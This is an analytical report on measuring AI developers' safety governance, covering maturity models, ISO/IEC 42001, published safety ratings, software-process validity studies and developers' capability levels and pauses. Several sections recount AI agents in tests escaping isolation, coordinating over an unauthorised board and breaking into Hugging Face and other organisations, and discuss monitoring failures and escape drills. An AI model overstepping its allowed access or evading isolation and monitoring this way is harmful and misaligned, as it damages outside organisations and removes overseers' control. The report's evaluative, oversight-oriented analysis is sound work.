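Maturity models apply a similar scale to a whole programme or organisation. A recent example is the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026), for companies that want to secure their use of AI. Its five levels, which come from the older Capability Maturity Model, are, from lowest to highest, Initial, Repeatable, Defined, Capable and Efficient.

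The model covers twelve categories, including governance, security monitoring, data security and incident response. Each category has one to three "control objectives" at every level from level 2 up. Level 1 has none because it describes a company with no AI-specific security yet. A separate document explains why each objective is a good sign of its level and what evidence an assessor should look at, such as logs, training records and decision documents.

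The Alliance describes these levels as qualitative. Assessors don't calculate a level from percentages, as they do in ISO/IEC 33020, and a company that meets an objective is only "likely at or near" that level. Some categories depend on others, but the Alliance treats these dependencies as guidance rather than strict requirements.

The ISO/IEC rule that lower levels must be fully achieved wouldn't work well here anyway. One of the Alliance's example level 2 objectives is for staff to reconcile three sources of information by hand. A company that has automated this job no longer meets the objective as written, though its security has probably improved.

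The Alliance advises most companies not to aim for level 5 in most categories, because the last step is expensive and often reduces risk only slightly. It suggests level 3 or 4 in many categories for a typical large company, and level 2 or 3 for a company that is small or just starting out. A frontier developer could similarly vary its targets, but based on how dangerous its models are. It might need a level 4 process to guard the weights of a model that can break into hardened systems, but only a level 2 process for a harmless model.

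The model is better for planning than for comparing companies. The Alliance suggests starting with a 30-minute self-assessment, and companies may replace an objective with another that represents the same level. Two companies that both claim level 3 may therefore have met different objectives, and both may have rated themselves without any outside check. A rating by an outsider who examined the logs would be much better evidence of what a company does than the quick self-assessment.

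The Alliance's model also leaves out testing new AI models for dangerous capabilities, which is the work that matters most for capability levels. Its "model security" category covers choosing, approving and protecting models, which is what a company that buys AI needs. A frontier developer could reach level 4 in all twelve categories without checking whether its model helps people make biological weapons.

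The Alliance has a separate scheme for AI agents. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes it as having four maturity levels, with agents getting more autonomy as they prove trustworthy. A higher maturity level therefore gives an agent more freedom, whereas a higher capability level in a safety framework usually means more restrictions. An agent with a high capability level and a low maturity level would need the tightest control.

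### What an ISO/IEC 42001 audit adds

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI. Besides security, it covers leadership, staff competence and the life cycle of AI systems. Auditors judge whether an organisation meets the standard's requirements, not how advanced its processes are. They record any unmet requirement as a nonconformity, which the organisation must address to get or keep its certificate.

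In the testing example above, the auditor would check whether the gaps in the test reports break a record-keeping requirement. If they do, the 95% for achieving the purpose doesn't make up for them. If they don't, the developer could get the same certificate as a competitor whose testing is at level 4. The certificate shows that a company has met a minimum, while process levels can show how far above it the company is.

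Auditors normally look at records and talk to staff, so an audit is better evidence of conduct than a review of published policies. But they examine only a sample, and only the parts of the organisation that the certificate covers. The standard also lets each organisation set its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a developer could conform to it while setting its capability levels far too high, provided it followed its own procedure.

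### Rating the frameworks

Frontier developers don't publish process levels, so outsiders can rate only what is public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the non-profit SaferAI, rates twelve developers on their published frameworks alone. SaferAI scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria and published a reason for every score. The criteria come from practices in high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

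Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that matched the best existing one on every criterion would score 54%, which is encouraging because some company had already published each of the commitments it would contain. The 54% may be slightly too high, though, because the highest of twelve scores on a criterion is more likely to be one where SaferAI was generous.

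Meta scored highest of the twelve developers for setting a risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Meta described the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent, and xAI gave figures for deaths and economic damage. But no developer combined the size of a harm with the probability it would accept, and none documented how it had set its tolerance.

The governance scores showed that companies had adopted established practices unevenly. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, but Anthropic scored 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for internal audit, and none promised not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators.

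SaferAI explains that its criteria measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it. A company could score well for defining a capability level that is far too high. The South Korean developer Naver scored 10% overall but 90% for stating how often it would test its models, because it had promised to test them every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. Only Naver's own records could show whether staff ran those tests on time.

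SaferAI's description of a 75% score includes the phrase "Implementation appears thorough", though its researchers saw only the frameworks. This wording could lead readers to mistake a high score, which reflects a detailed document, for evidence of good practice.

The one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI also depends on the weights. If analysing and evaluating risks counted twice as much as each of the other areas, OpenAI would lead 32.2% to 31.6%. SaferAI had two more researchers review the first scores and discuss them until few disagreements remained. This probably improved the scores, but it doesn't show how closely separate teams would agree. SaferAI also discloses that it helped G42, which came third with 24%, write its framework.

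At least one of the scores is out of date. SaferAI's 34% score for Anthropic is for version 2.2 of the company's policy, which Anthropic replaced with version 3.0 in February 2026.

### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded each company in the areas they knew about. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, with an A as 4.0 and an F as 0, and averaged them for each area. It then averaged the area scores to get each company's overall score.

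The table compares the overall results with three of the six areas. It also gives the SaferAI scores, with a dash where SaferAI had no framework to rate.

| Company | SaferAI framework score | Index overall | Index: risk assessment | Index: safety frameworks | Index: current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C |
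| Meta | 21% | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | – | D- (0.88) | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D- (0.87) | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | 16% | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | – | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The index rates a mixture of documents, conduct and results. The grades for safety frameworks cover published documents. The grades for risk assessment cover tests that companies have carried out, such as trials of whether a model helps people do harm. The grades for current harms partly cover results, including safety benchmark scores and serious incidents, but they also cover military work and user privacy.

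A company's results can differ widely between these areas. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework, yet both got a C- for current harms, while Meta has a framework and got a D-. The overall grade doesn't show these differences, so the separate grades are more useful for checking whether a company's documents match its behaviour.

Even the grades for conduct depend heavily on what companies choose to report. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Benchmark scores and press investigations provide some outside evidence, but the institute can't see, for example, how much a company spends to protect its weights. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. An assessor with access to test dates, warnings and exceptions could rate conduct much more directly.

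Some indicators don't measure safety processes. Companies get credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Both may reflect something of a company's attitude, but a developer could test its models perfectly without doing either.

Small score changes between editions of a safety index mean little. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, gave OpenAI a score of 2.31, a C+. By July the score had dropped by 0.03, enough to lower the grade to a C. The institute had meanwhile added two indicators to the index and an expert to its panel, and either change could easily account for the difference.

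xAI's score fell much further, from 1.17 to 0.65. That is more likely to reflect a real change, but xAI had also stopped answering the survey, and the institute acknowledges that it is difficult to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice.

The experts could weigh the indicators within each area as they saw fit. This lets a specialist give more weight to an unusually serious failure, but two experts could grade the same evidence differently. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the panel disagreed. SaferAI's method is narrower, but it publishes the reasons for its scores, which makes them easier to challenge.

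The two ratings aren't fully independent either. The institute's experts did their own grading of the safety frameworks, but they used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. If both ratings rank Anthropic's framework first, the institute's rating only weakly confirms SaferAI's.

Mistral objected that the index doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral publishes its models' weights, so the objection is fair for some indicators, such as whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training. But a company that publishes weights can still publish a safety framework, as Mistral promised to do in Seoul in 2024. The institute was still recommending in July 2026 that Mistral do so.

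## Do governance scores predict safer conduct?

Nobody appears to have shown that AI developers with higher governance scores behave more safely. No published study seems to have compared separate teams' ratings of the same developers, or followed rated developers to see which had fewer or milder failures. The best evidence comes from software engineering, where researchers have tested process levels on ordinary software projects since the 1990s.

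For a governance score to be valid, different raters have to reach similar scores from the same evidence, and the items they rate have to cover the parts of the process that matter. Companies with higher scores also have to do better afterwards, which researchers call predictive validity. Outcomes from before the scoring are a weaker test, because a rater who already knows about an accident will probably mark the company down for it. The Future of Life Institute counts serious incidents in its grades, so testing an edition of its index against incidents it already includes would be partly circular.

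Agreement between raters can look better than it is. Suppose two raters each decide that a company kept 90% of its promises, but pick which ones at random. They will still agree about 82% of the time. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If the raters agreed on 85% of the promises, kappa would be only 0.17, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

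El Emam, Briand and Smith measured agreement on an early version of ISO/IEC 15504, the predecessor of the 33020 scale. Two assessors independently rated 21 examples of 15 software processes. Their agreement fell below the researchers' minimum on six of the 15 processes. In three of those six cases, an internal or external assessor was systematically biased. A later evaluation of a revised draft found high agreement, so the problem seems fixable. But most people who rate AI developers lack the inside access to companies that those assessors had.

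### What process levels predicted in software

El Emam and Birk (1999), in *Validating the ISO/IEC 15504 Measure of Software Requirements Analysis Process Capability*, tested whether the ratings predicted project outcomes in 56 projects across 29 organisations. Assessors had rated each project's requirements analysis, the work of establishing what the software had to do. A project's score was the sum of its ratings on the five attributes at levels 1 to 3. The assessment's sponsor or a senior colleague then judged the project from "poor" to "excellent" on six outcomes, such as productivity and keeping to budget.

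A companion paper, El Emam and Birk's *Validating the ISO/IEC 15504 Measures of Software Development Process Capability* (1999), covers three more processes. The table lists the outcomes that improved with the process score. El Emam and Birk counted a link only if the correlation was at least 0.3 and statistically significant. They treated organisations with more than 50 IT staff as large.

| Process | Projects in large / small organisations | Linked outcomes, large | Linked outcomes, small |
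|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements analysis | 34 / 22 | Productivity | None |
| Design | 27 / 18 | Budget, schedule, customer satisfaction, meeting requirements, morale | Schedule |
| Coding | 14 / 18 | Budget | None |
| Integration and testing | 18 / 18 | Productivity | None |

Large organisations had eight links out of a possible 24, and small ones had one. The link between requirements analysis and productivity was strong, with a correlation of about 0.63. But teams with better ratings for requirements analysis got slightly worse marks for meeting the requirements, in both large and small organisations. Both correlations were weak enough to be chance, though they are still a reason not to assume that a well-run process achieves its purpose. Better-rated testing also went with higher productivity, but El Emam and Birk did not detect a link between testing ratings and how well the software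 met its requirements.

The outcomes in these studies were opinions, so a sponsor who had paid for an assessment and knew it had gone well might have judged the project more kindly. That could have inflated the links, though it wouldn't easily explain why they appeared mostly in large organisations.

El Emam and Birk also explain why a total score can predict well even if most of its parts don't. Suppose a total adds up ratings of $k$ processes, all on the same scale. If the average correlation between a single rating and the outcome is $\bar r_{o}$, and the average correlation between any two ratings is $\bar r_{b}$, then the correlation between the total and the outcome is

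$$r_{\text{total}} = \frac{k\,\bar r_{o}}{\sqrt{k + k(k-1)\,\bar r_{b}}}$$

In their example there are five processes, $\bar r_{b}$ is 0.3, and the total has a correlation of about 0.6 with performance. That requires an average $\bar r_{o}$ of 0.39, which could come from one process at 0.95 and four at 0.25. This might not matter to a customer choosing a supplier, because the total still predicts performance. But a manager who used the total to decide what to improve could spend most of the budget on the four processes that hardly matter. SaferAI's total for an AI developer combines 65 criteria, so even if it predicted safety, it wouldn't show which of them were worth adopting.

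### Defects instead of opinions

Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, studied 30 software products from one large IT company. They used a more objective measure of results, the number of defects found in system and acceptance testing relative to the product's size. Products developed when the company was at a higher level on the Capability Maturity Model had fewer defects for their size. The extra process work took effort, but having fewer defects to fix saved more effort than that, so the products took less time and effort overall.

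An average defect may be trivial, though, and AI developers write safety frameworks to prevent the worst failures. Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2011), in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, looked at 7,545 defects in one company's inventory system, recorded over twenty years as the company rose from level 1 to level 5. At higher levels, a defect was less likely to be severe. The benefit was greatest for large or complex software and smaller where the requirements were ambiguous or incomplete.

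Studying one company removes many differences between organisations, but programming tools and the staff's experience may also have improved over the same twenty years. Harter and colleagues also mention that after nine years of process improvement at Hewlett-Packard, defect density had fallen by a factor of six, but critical and serious errors had fallen by a factor of only 2.5.

*An Empirical Review of Software Process Assessments* (El Emam and Goldenson, 1999) concludes that the evidence on the whole supports assessments as a tool for improvement. The published studies are probably too favourable, because researchers are less likely to submit results that show no effect, and many people in the field had an interest in the outcome. A study of fifteen projects in a single organisation found only weak relationships.

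Companies had also widely adopted maturity models before much of this evidence existed. El Emam and Goldenson compare them with an earlier theory by Nolan, who derived stages of growth for computing departments from the budgets of three firms. The stages appeared in textbooks, but researchers who tested the theory failed to confirm most of its predictions. People are now adopting maturity models for AI, but few have tested them yet.

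### Would the same hold for AI developers?

The software results give some reason to expect that a well-run testing process helps. The leading AI developers have far more than 50 technical staff, so they resemble the organisations in which El Emam and Birk found most of their links. But there are several reasons to doubt that the results apply to AI developers.

Harter and colleagues found process improvement less useful when requirements are unclear, as they often are for AI models. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a general-purpose agent should do in every situation. A team could follow its procedure perfectly and still train a model that behaves in a way the procedure doesn't cover.

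Ordinary software defects are common enough to count, but severe harms from AI are not. Researchers would have to use milder outcomes, such as agents leaving their test environment or safeguards failing after release, and show that these are related to severe harm.

Software assessors rated what project teams did, while SaferAI rates what developers have published. Evidence that the software ratings predict performance is therefore only weak evidence that SaferAI's ratings are predictive.

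Finally, there are too few developers for a reliable comparison. SaferAI rated twelve, and with that many, a correlation has to be above about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, a researcher would need about 85 developers. It would be more practical to study individual releases or test runs, as the software researchers did with projects and products. Developers would have to share their records, and researchers would have to allow for similarities between releases from the same developer.

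### A test on simulated hospitals

Simulation is one possible way to address the shortage of data. Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026, *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*) propose a framework for hospitals that use AI agents, with a maturity model that sets a numerical threshold for each level. They tested both on simulated small, medium and large healthcare organisations over six months. Each organisation had one of four arrangements: no governance, a simple register of its agents, a light version of the US government's AI risk framework, or the new framework.

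The new framework reduced incidents by 56% to 63% compared with no governance. Only organisations that used the framework reached level 2 of the maturity model, and they did so in 18% to 21% of runs. Prakash and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that the maturity model can distinguish between kinds of governance.

But they had assumed the probability of every event, the rate at which each kind of governance would detect problems, and how quickly staff would adopt it. A simpler simulation shows why this can't validate the framework. Suppose a hospital has ten incidents a month, and a researcher assumes that a new policy prevents 60% of them. The simulation will produce about four incidents a month. Running it 10,000 times makes this estimate more precise and the difference from ten highly statistically significant. But it provides no evidence that the policy prevents 60% of incidents,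 because no result could have contradicted that assumption.

The design of the comparison also favoured the new framework. One of its largest advantages was in cancelling the credentials of agents no longer in use. The framework automates this task, and the simulated alternatives had no explicit equivalent.

Even on these assumptions, the maturity model doesn't distinguish very well between organisations with the full framework and those with no governance. In about four runs out of five, an organisation with the full framework stayed below level 2, like one with no governance. A hospital that scored level 1 could therefore have the full framework or no governance.

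The simulation is more useful for deciding what to measure. When Prakash and colleagues assumed that adoption stalled, the simulated benefit fell by about 80%, so a real trial should record how many departments use the framework as well as whether the hospital has bought it. The trial could introduce the framework in randomly chosen hospitals first and compare their incidents with those in the other hospitals.

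### The break-in at Hugging Face

The incidents of 2026 provide a little real evidence about AI developers. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

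SaferAI had already rated these two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, first and second of twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. If no other rated developer had such an incident, and the scores were unrelated to who did, the chance that it would be exactly these two was one in 66. A naive reading would take this as evidence that good frameworks make developers more dangerous.

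A better explanation is that both the scores and the incidents depend on other things. OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the most capable models and test them heavily for hacking, so they have more opportunities for this kind of accident. They also publish more. A developer near the bottom of the ranking may have had no incidents, or may have had some that it didn't notice or report.

Looking harder for incidents uncovers more of them, which can easily make the safer company look worse. Suppose one company has ten incidents in a year and finds eight, while another has twenty and finds two. The safer company appears to have four times as many incidents. Counting only the incidents that outsiders found would reduce this bias, though the count would still depend on how alert the victims were. A fairer test would have an outside assessor stage the same twenty harmless escapes at each company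 and count how many its staff detected.

SaferAI's detailed findings were more useful than its ranking. It had found that developers' measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped" and mostly described open research, and that most developers scored near zero for promising to look for unknown risks. These findings pointed towards the kind of failure that happened in July, but they applied to nearly the whole industry, so they couldn't have predicted which company would have the accident. SaferAI's definition of containment covers people stealing a model or a model copying itself out of the company. An agent that attacks another company from inside a test doesn't fit either case well.

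According to the published accounts, isolation failed first, and then monitoring failed to stop the agents in time. Most metrics a developer might have reported beforehand would not have predicted these failures. A company can finish every test before release and still lose control of an agent during one of them. It can also report that staff decided how to handle every warning within two days, even if its monitors never raised a warning about the loss of control.

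Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, so this incident would have counted toward the share that outsiders reported first, though only after the harm was done. Measuring how often controls failed could have given an earlier warning, but only if OpenAI had tested its isolation against a large group of agents working together.

The most useful measures would probably have been the time OpenAI took to detect a staged escape and the share of agents' actions that its monitoring covered. OpenAI's later replay of the July records was close to such a drill. OpenAI detected the real escape in September in 15 minutes, whereas in July it needed a week after the attack ended to identify its own agents. Two incidents of different sizes can't establish a trend, but they are more direct evidence about monitoring than a change in OpenAI's overall grade.

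### When a score becomes a target

Even a score that predicted safety today might stop doing so once developers had a reason to raise it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. This happens because a score usually rewards several kinds of work, some of which take much less time than others. Suppose a company has ten weeks of staff time. Writing a policy takes one week and earns five points, while setting up regular escape drills takes all ten weeks and also earns five. A company that wants a high score will write ten policies and earn 50 points. Companies with many policies may also have been the ones that ran drills before anyone cared about the score, but once companies try to raise it, having many policies is only weak evidence that they run drills.

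Software maturity levels were subject to this pressure from the start, because the US Department of Defense wanted them partly to help choose contractors. AI developers face a milder version. SaferAI expects public ratings to push companies to improve, and it suggests a specific improvement for every criterion. The suggestions help companies that want better governance, but another company could copy them into its framework and change nothing else.

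The law, however, can discourage firm promises. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it isn't yet clear what would count as a violation. A firm promise therefore raises both a company's score and its legal risk. Some companies may respond by making precise promises about easy tasks and vague promises about hard ones.

Penalties for incidents can also encourage companies to hide them. Suppose a company loses ten points for reporting an incident, and there is a 20% chance that someone will discover an incident it hides. Reporting is then the better choice only if the penalty for hiding an incident is more than 50 points. Raters could raise that penalty or deduct fewer points for incidents that companies report themselves.

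Assessors can make a score harder to game by waiting until the year has ended to choose which releases to examine, and by reading the original records instead of a summary. They can also change some items without notice and keep others fixed so that scores remain comparable across years. Unannounced staged escapes also help, because the easiest way to score well on them is to have monitoring that works. Assessors would have to vary these drills, or a company could train its monitors to recognise the staged escapes and still miss real ones.

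## What have developers done with the levels they set themselves?

Developers write their own levels, test their own models against them and decide what to do about the results. Since spring 2025, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each announced that a model had reached or might have reached a level, and each time they strengthened their controls. They have also rewritten many of their levels, sometimes when a model was close to one.

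### Levels reached

| Date | Model | Level | What decided it | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (Google) | Alert threshold for cyberattacks | Test results | Sped up its work on safeguards |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Biological weapons level that requires ASL-3 | Precaution | Applied ASL-3 |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | High, biology | Precaution | Applied its High safeguards |
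| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | High, cyber | Precaution | Applied its High safeguards |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra (OpenAI) | Critical, cyber: "cannot rule out" | Tests and expert judgement | Paused Astra work that fell short of stricter security rules |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra (OpenAI) | Critical, cyber | More tests and expert judgement | Released it two days later, with limits on advanced cyber work |

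Google seems to be the only developer whose test results were enough to show that a model had reached a set level, and that level was only an early warning. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro performed well enough on cyber tests to pass the alert threshold. Google thought a revised version might reach the critical level within months, so it started preparing.

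Most of the other decisions were precautions. Claude Opus 4's uplift of 2.53× was within the range Anthropic considered acceptable, but the company couldn't rule out that the model had reached the level. OpenAI made a similar choice two months later with ChatGPT agent, a system that can use a web browser and other tools. *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) reports no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had already announced in June 2025 that it was strengthening its biological safeguards, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

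OpenAI also had some warning before it released its first model rated High in cybersecurity. Its models' scores on a set of hacking puzzles rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* reports that chief executive Sam Altman then said the next updates to Codex, OpenAI's coding model, would reach High. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and, according to its system card, treated the model as High as a precaution.

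OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. These are scores suggesting that a model may have reached a capability level. Under OpenAI's framework, the internal Safety Advisory Group may clear a model that scores below them without further evidence. If a model scores above them, the group weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. Because a low score can be enough to clear a model, it is easier to clear one by mistake when a test is too hard or the testers didn't bring out the model's full ability.

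The table can't include levels that a developer should have declared but didn't. At least two cases are doubtful. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra concluded that Anthropic had crossed its level for AI research, and in July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says Astra wasn't involved in the attack, so the agents must have run on models that OpenAI hadn't placed at Critical. A model can reach Critical by carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets when given a high-level goal. The agents broke into a real company, but people could reasonably disagree about whether its systems were hardened or the attack was novel.

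### Astra and the promise to halt

When OpenAI wrote its framework in April 2025, it hadn't decided which safeguards a Critical model would need. It promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified them. It also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise the framework, but it released Astra under the old one. Some training and testing of Astra continued in August because it met the new security rules, while a significant number of other jobs stayed on hold.

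OpenAI probably didn't break its promise as written. On 7 August it had found only that it couldn't rule out Critical, and it soon set stricter requirements for isolation and monitoring. But the promise is weak, because OpenAI can end the halt by writing a standard it considers good enough. OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after its first announcement about Critical. It may have been able to move that fast because it had been strengthening the same controls since the July attack, but it also had a commercial reason to decide quickly that they were sufficient.

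The Critical level had some effect of its own. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI already required its new monitoring during training and evaluations that used tools. Once it thought Astra might be Critical, it extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools.

### Levels dropped, added and reworded

*Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls OpenAI's framework "a living document", and OpenAI made several changes to its levels in April 2025. It removed the "low" and "medium" levels because it hadn't used them in practice. It stopped tracking persuasion because the risks didn't fit its definition of severe harm. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added its exploratory level for harmful manipulation that September.

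OpenAI also split up its category for model autonomy. It kept the levels for AI self-improvement, but made long-range autonomy, which includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without human direction, a research category with no level. OpenAI explained that its account of how long-range autonomy could cause harm wasn't mature enough. Fifteen months later, its agents broke into Hugging Face. A level for long-range autonomy would have given OpenAI a reason to test for this ability and decide in advance which controls it required, though it might not have prevented the break-in.

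Google has since removed a number from its cyber level. In 2025 the level covered any model that could reduce the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more, according to Newman and colleagues. The current version refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". The new wording isn't clearly looser. A model that cut the cost of attacks to a fifth might reach only the new level, if criminals then attacked far more often. A model that cut it to a twentieth might reach only the old level, if defenders could stop most of the attacks. But outsiders could at least have tried to measure a tenfold reduction in cost.

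Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. The new version no longer requires protection against theft by employees who can access the systems that process the model's weights. Such theft is very hard to prevent, so the narrower standard may be more realistic. But it is also easier to meet, and outsiders don't know whether Anthropic could have met the old one.

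The biggest revision was version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in February 2026. Anthropic had previously described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

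Anthropic said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, some with outside review. A fair argument for dropping the pledge is that if one careful company stops and the others don't, the least careful ones may end up with the most capable models. But competition is also the main reason a company might be tempted to go ahead without safeguards, so the pledge no longer applies when people would most want to rely on it.

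Version 3.0 also removed the cyber category, so Anthropic's policy had no cyber level when the company announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Its controls on hacking may be good, but the policy doesn't tie them to what a model can do.

Two of the four later versions up to July clarified the level for a doubling in the speed of AI progress. Another, Anthropic's version 3.2 of 29 April, strengthened outside review of the company's risk reports.

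### Pauses and withheld releases

Both companies have also held back when their written levels didn't clearly require it. The table compares each case with the rules the company had published.

| When | What the company held back | What prompted it | What its written rules required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI: some training of models meant for release, for two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face | A review of the safeguards |
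| August 2026 | OpenAI: Astra work that fell short of new security rules | A possible Critical level | A halt at Critical, until OpenAI specified the safeguards |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent's escape onto the internet | A review of the safeguards |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor safety test results | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
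| November 2026 to at least January 2027 | Anthropic: its next pretraining run | No known incident | No delay, since Anthropic calls it voluntary |

Only the August pause of Astra work clearly follows from a capability level. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run that month, but because of both the July attack and the evidence about Astra. After the escape in September, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). Its framework requires a review when safeguards don't work as expected, so its managers went well beyond the written rule.

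GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI dropped the planned release after the model did worse on safety tests. OpenAI has since said it holds back models like this one when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The framework forbids releasing a model at High or above without sufficient safeguards, so it may well have required the delay. But it gives no pass mark for those tests, so other managers could have released the model after seeing the same results.

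Anthropic's delay of its next frontier model isn't tied to a capability level. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* that chief executive Dario Amodei called the delay voluntary. Anthropic plans to use the time to improve alignment, safeguards and the security of its weights, and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress. The company held back nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, which suggests a company can show restraint without a written promise. But nobody could have known in February that Anthropic would delay a model, so a competitor or regulator could not have planned around it.

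Neither company has said how much these decisions cost in total, but OpenAI mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its vice president of research and safety, Amelia Glaese, told reporters that staff couldn't proceed with their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that limiting Astra's cyber abilities also prevents customers from doing some legitimate security work.

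It is less clear how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Gupta reports that the company's shares rose about 9% on the day of the announcement, so the delay doesn't seem to have frightened investors. A company could also announce a safety delay for a training run that was already late. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, but outsiders would need to have seen the original schedule to rule it out.

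### Did the developers learn, or did they move the levels?

The developers can make a good case that they learned. They applied expensive controls before they had proof of danger, and OpenAI stopped work after incidents that its levels hadn't anticipated. Some revisions also fixed real problems, such as a "medium" level that had no effect and a level whose wording readers misunderstood.

Critics can point out that the companies loosened some commitments just as those commitments were about to matter. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* concludes that the frameworks may be better at improving a company's own practices than at holding it to account. The pauses do little to answer that criticism, because most followed an incident or a manager's decision. They are evidence that managers were cautious in 2026, but they don't show that the levels would have stopped less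 cautious managers.

A useful way to judge a revision is to apply the old and new versions to the same model and check whether the required action changes. For Claude Opus 4, the change to the security standard reduced what Anthropic had to defend against. Removing the cyber category changed no decision at the time, because the category had no threshold. Dropping the pledge to pause will matter only if Anthropic's safeguards are late while a competitor is close behind. This test gives more reason to be suspicious of the security change than counting the removed levels would.

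This test doesn't show why a company made a change. The published text would be the same whether Anthropic had decided months earlier that the old standard was unrealistic or had found shortly before the release that it couldn't meet that standard.

### What would a change log or outside approval add?

A change log helps outsiders tell whether a company has kept a promise or abandoned it. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic removed from its safety roadmap a goal to launch a set of ambitious research projects. It explained in its change log that it had launched the projects and replaced the goal with more detailed ones. Without the log, someone comparing the two roadmaps would have seen only that the goal was gone.

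The log would be more useful if each entry also listed the models the change affected, including unreleased ones, and the test results the company had when it made the change. Readers could then see whether the company had loosened a level before or after learning that a model would reach it. The company could withhold confidential details until it released the model.

OpenAI has promised something similar for one kind of change. If it loosens its safeguards in response to a competitor's poorly protected model, it must say so publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. That lets outsiders check each adjustment. But if several companies in turn settle for being slightly stricter than the weakest, standards could fall across the industry even though each company's log looks reasonable.

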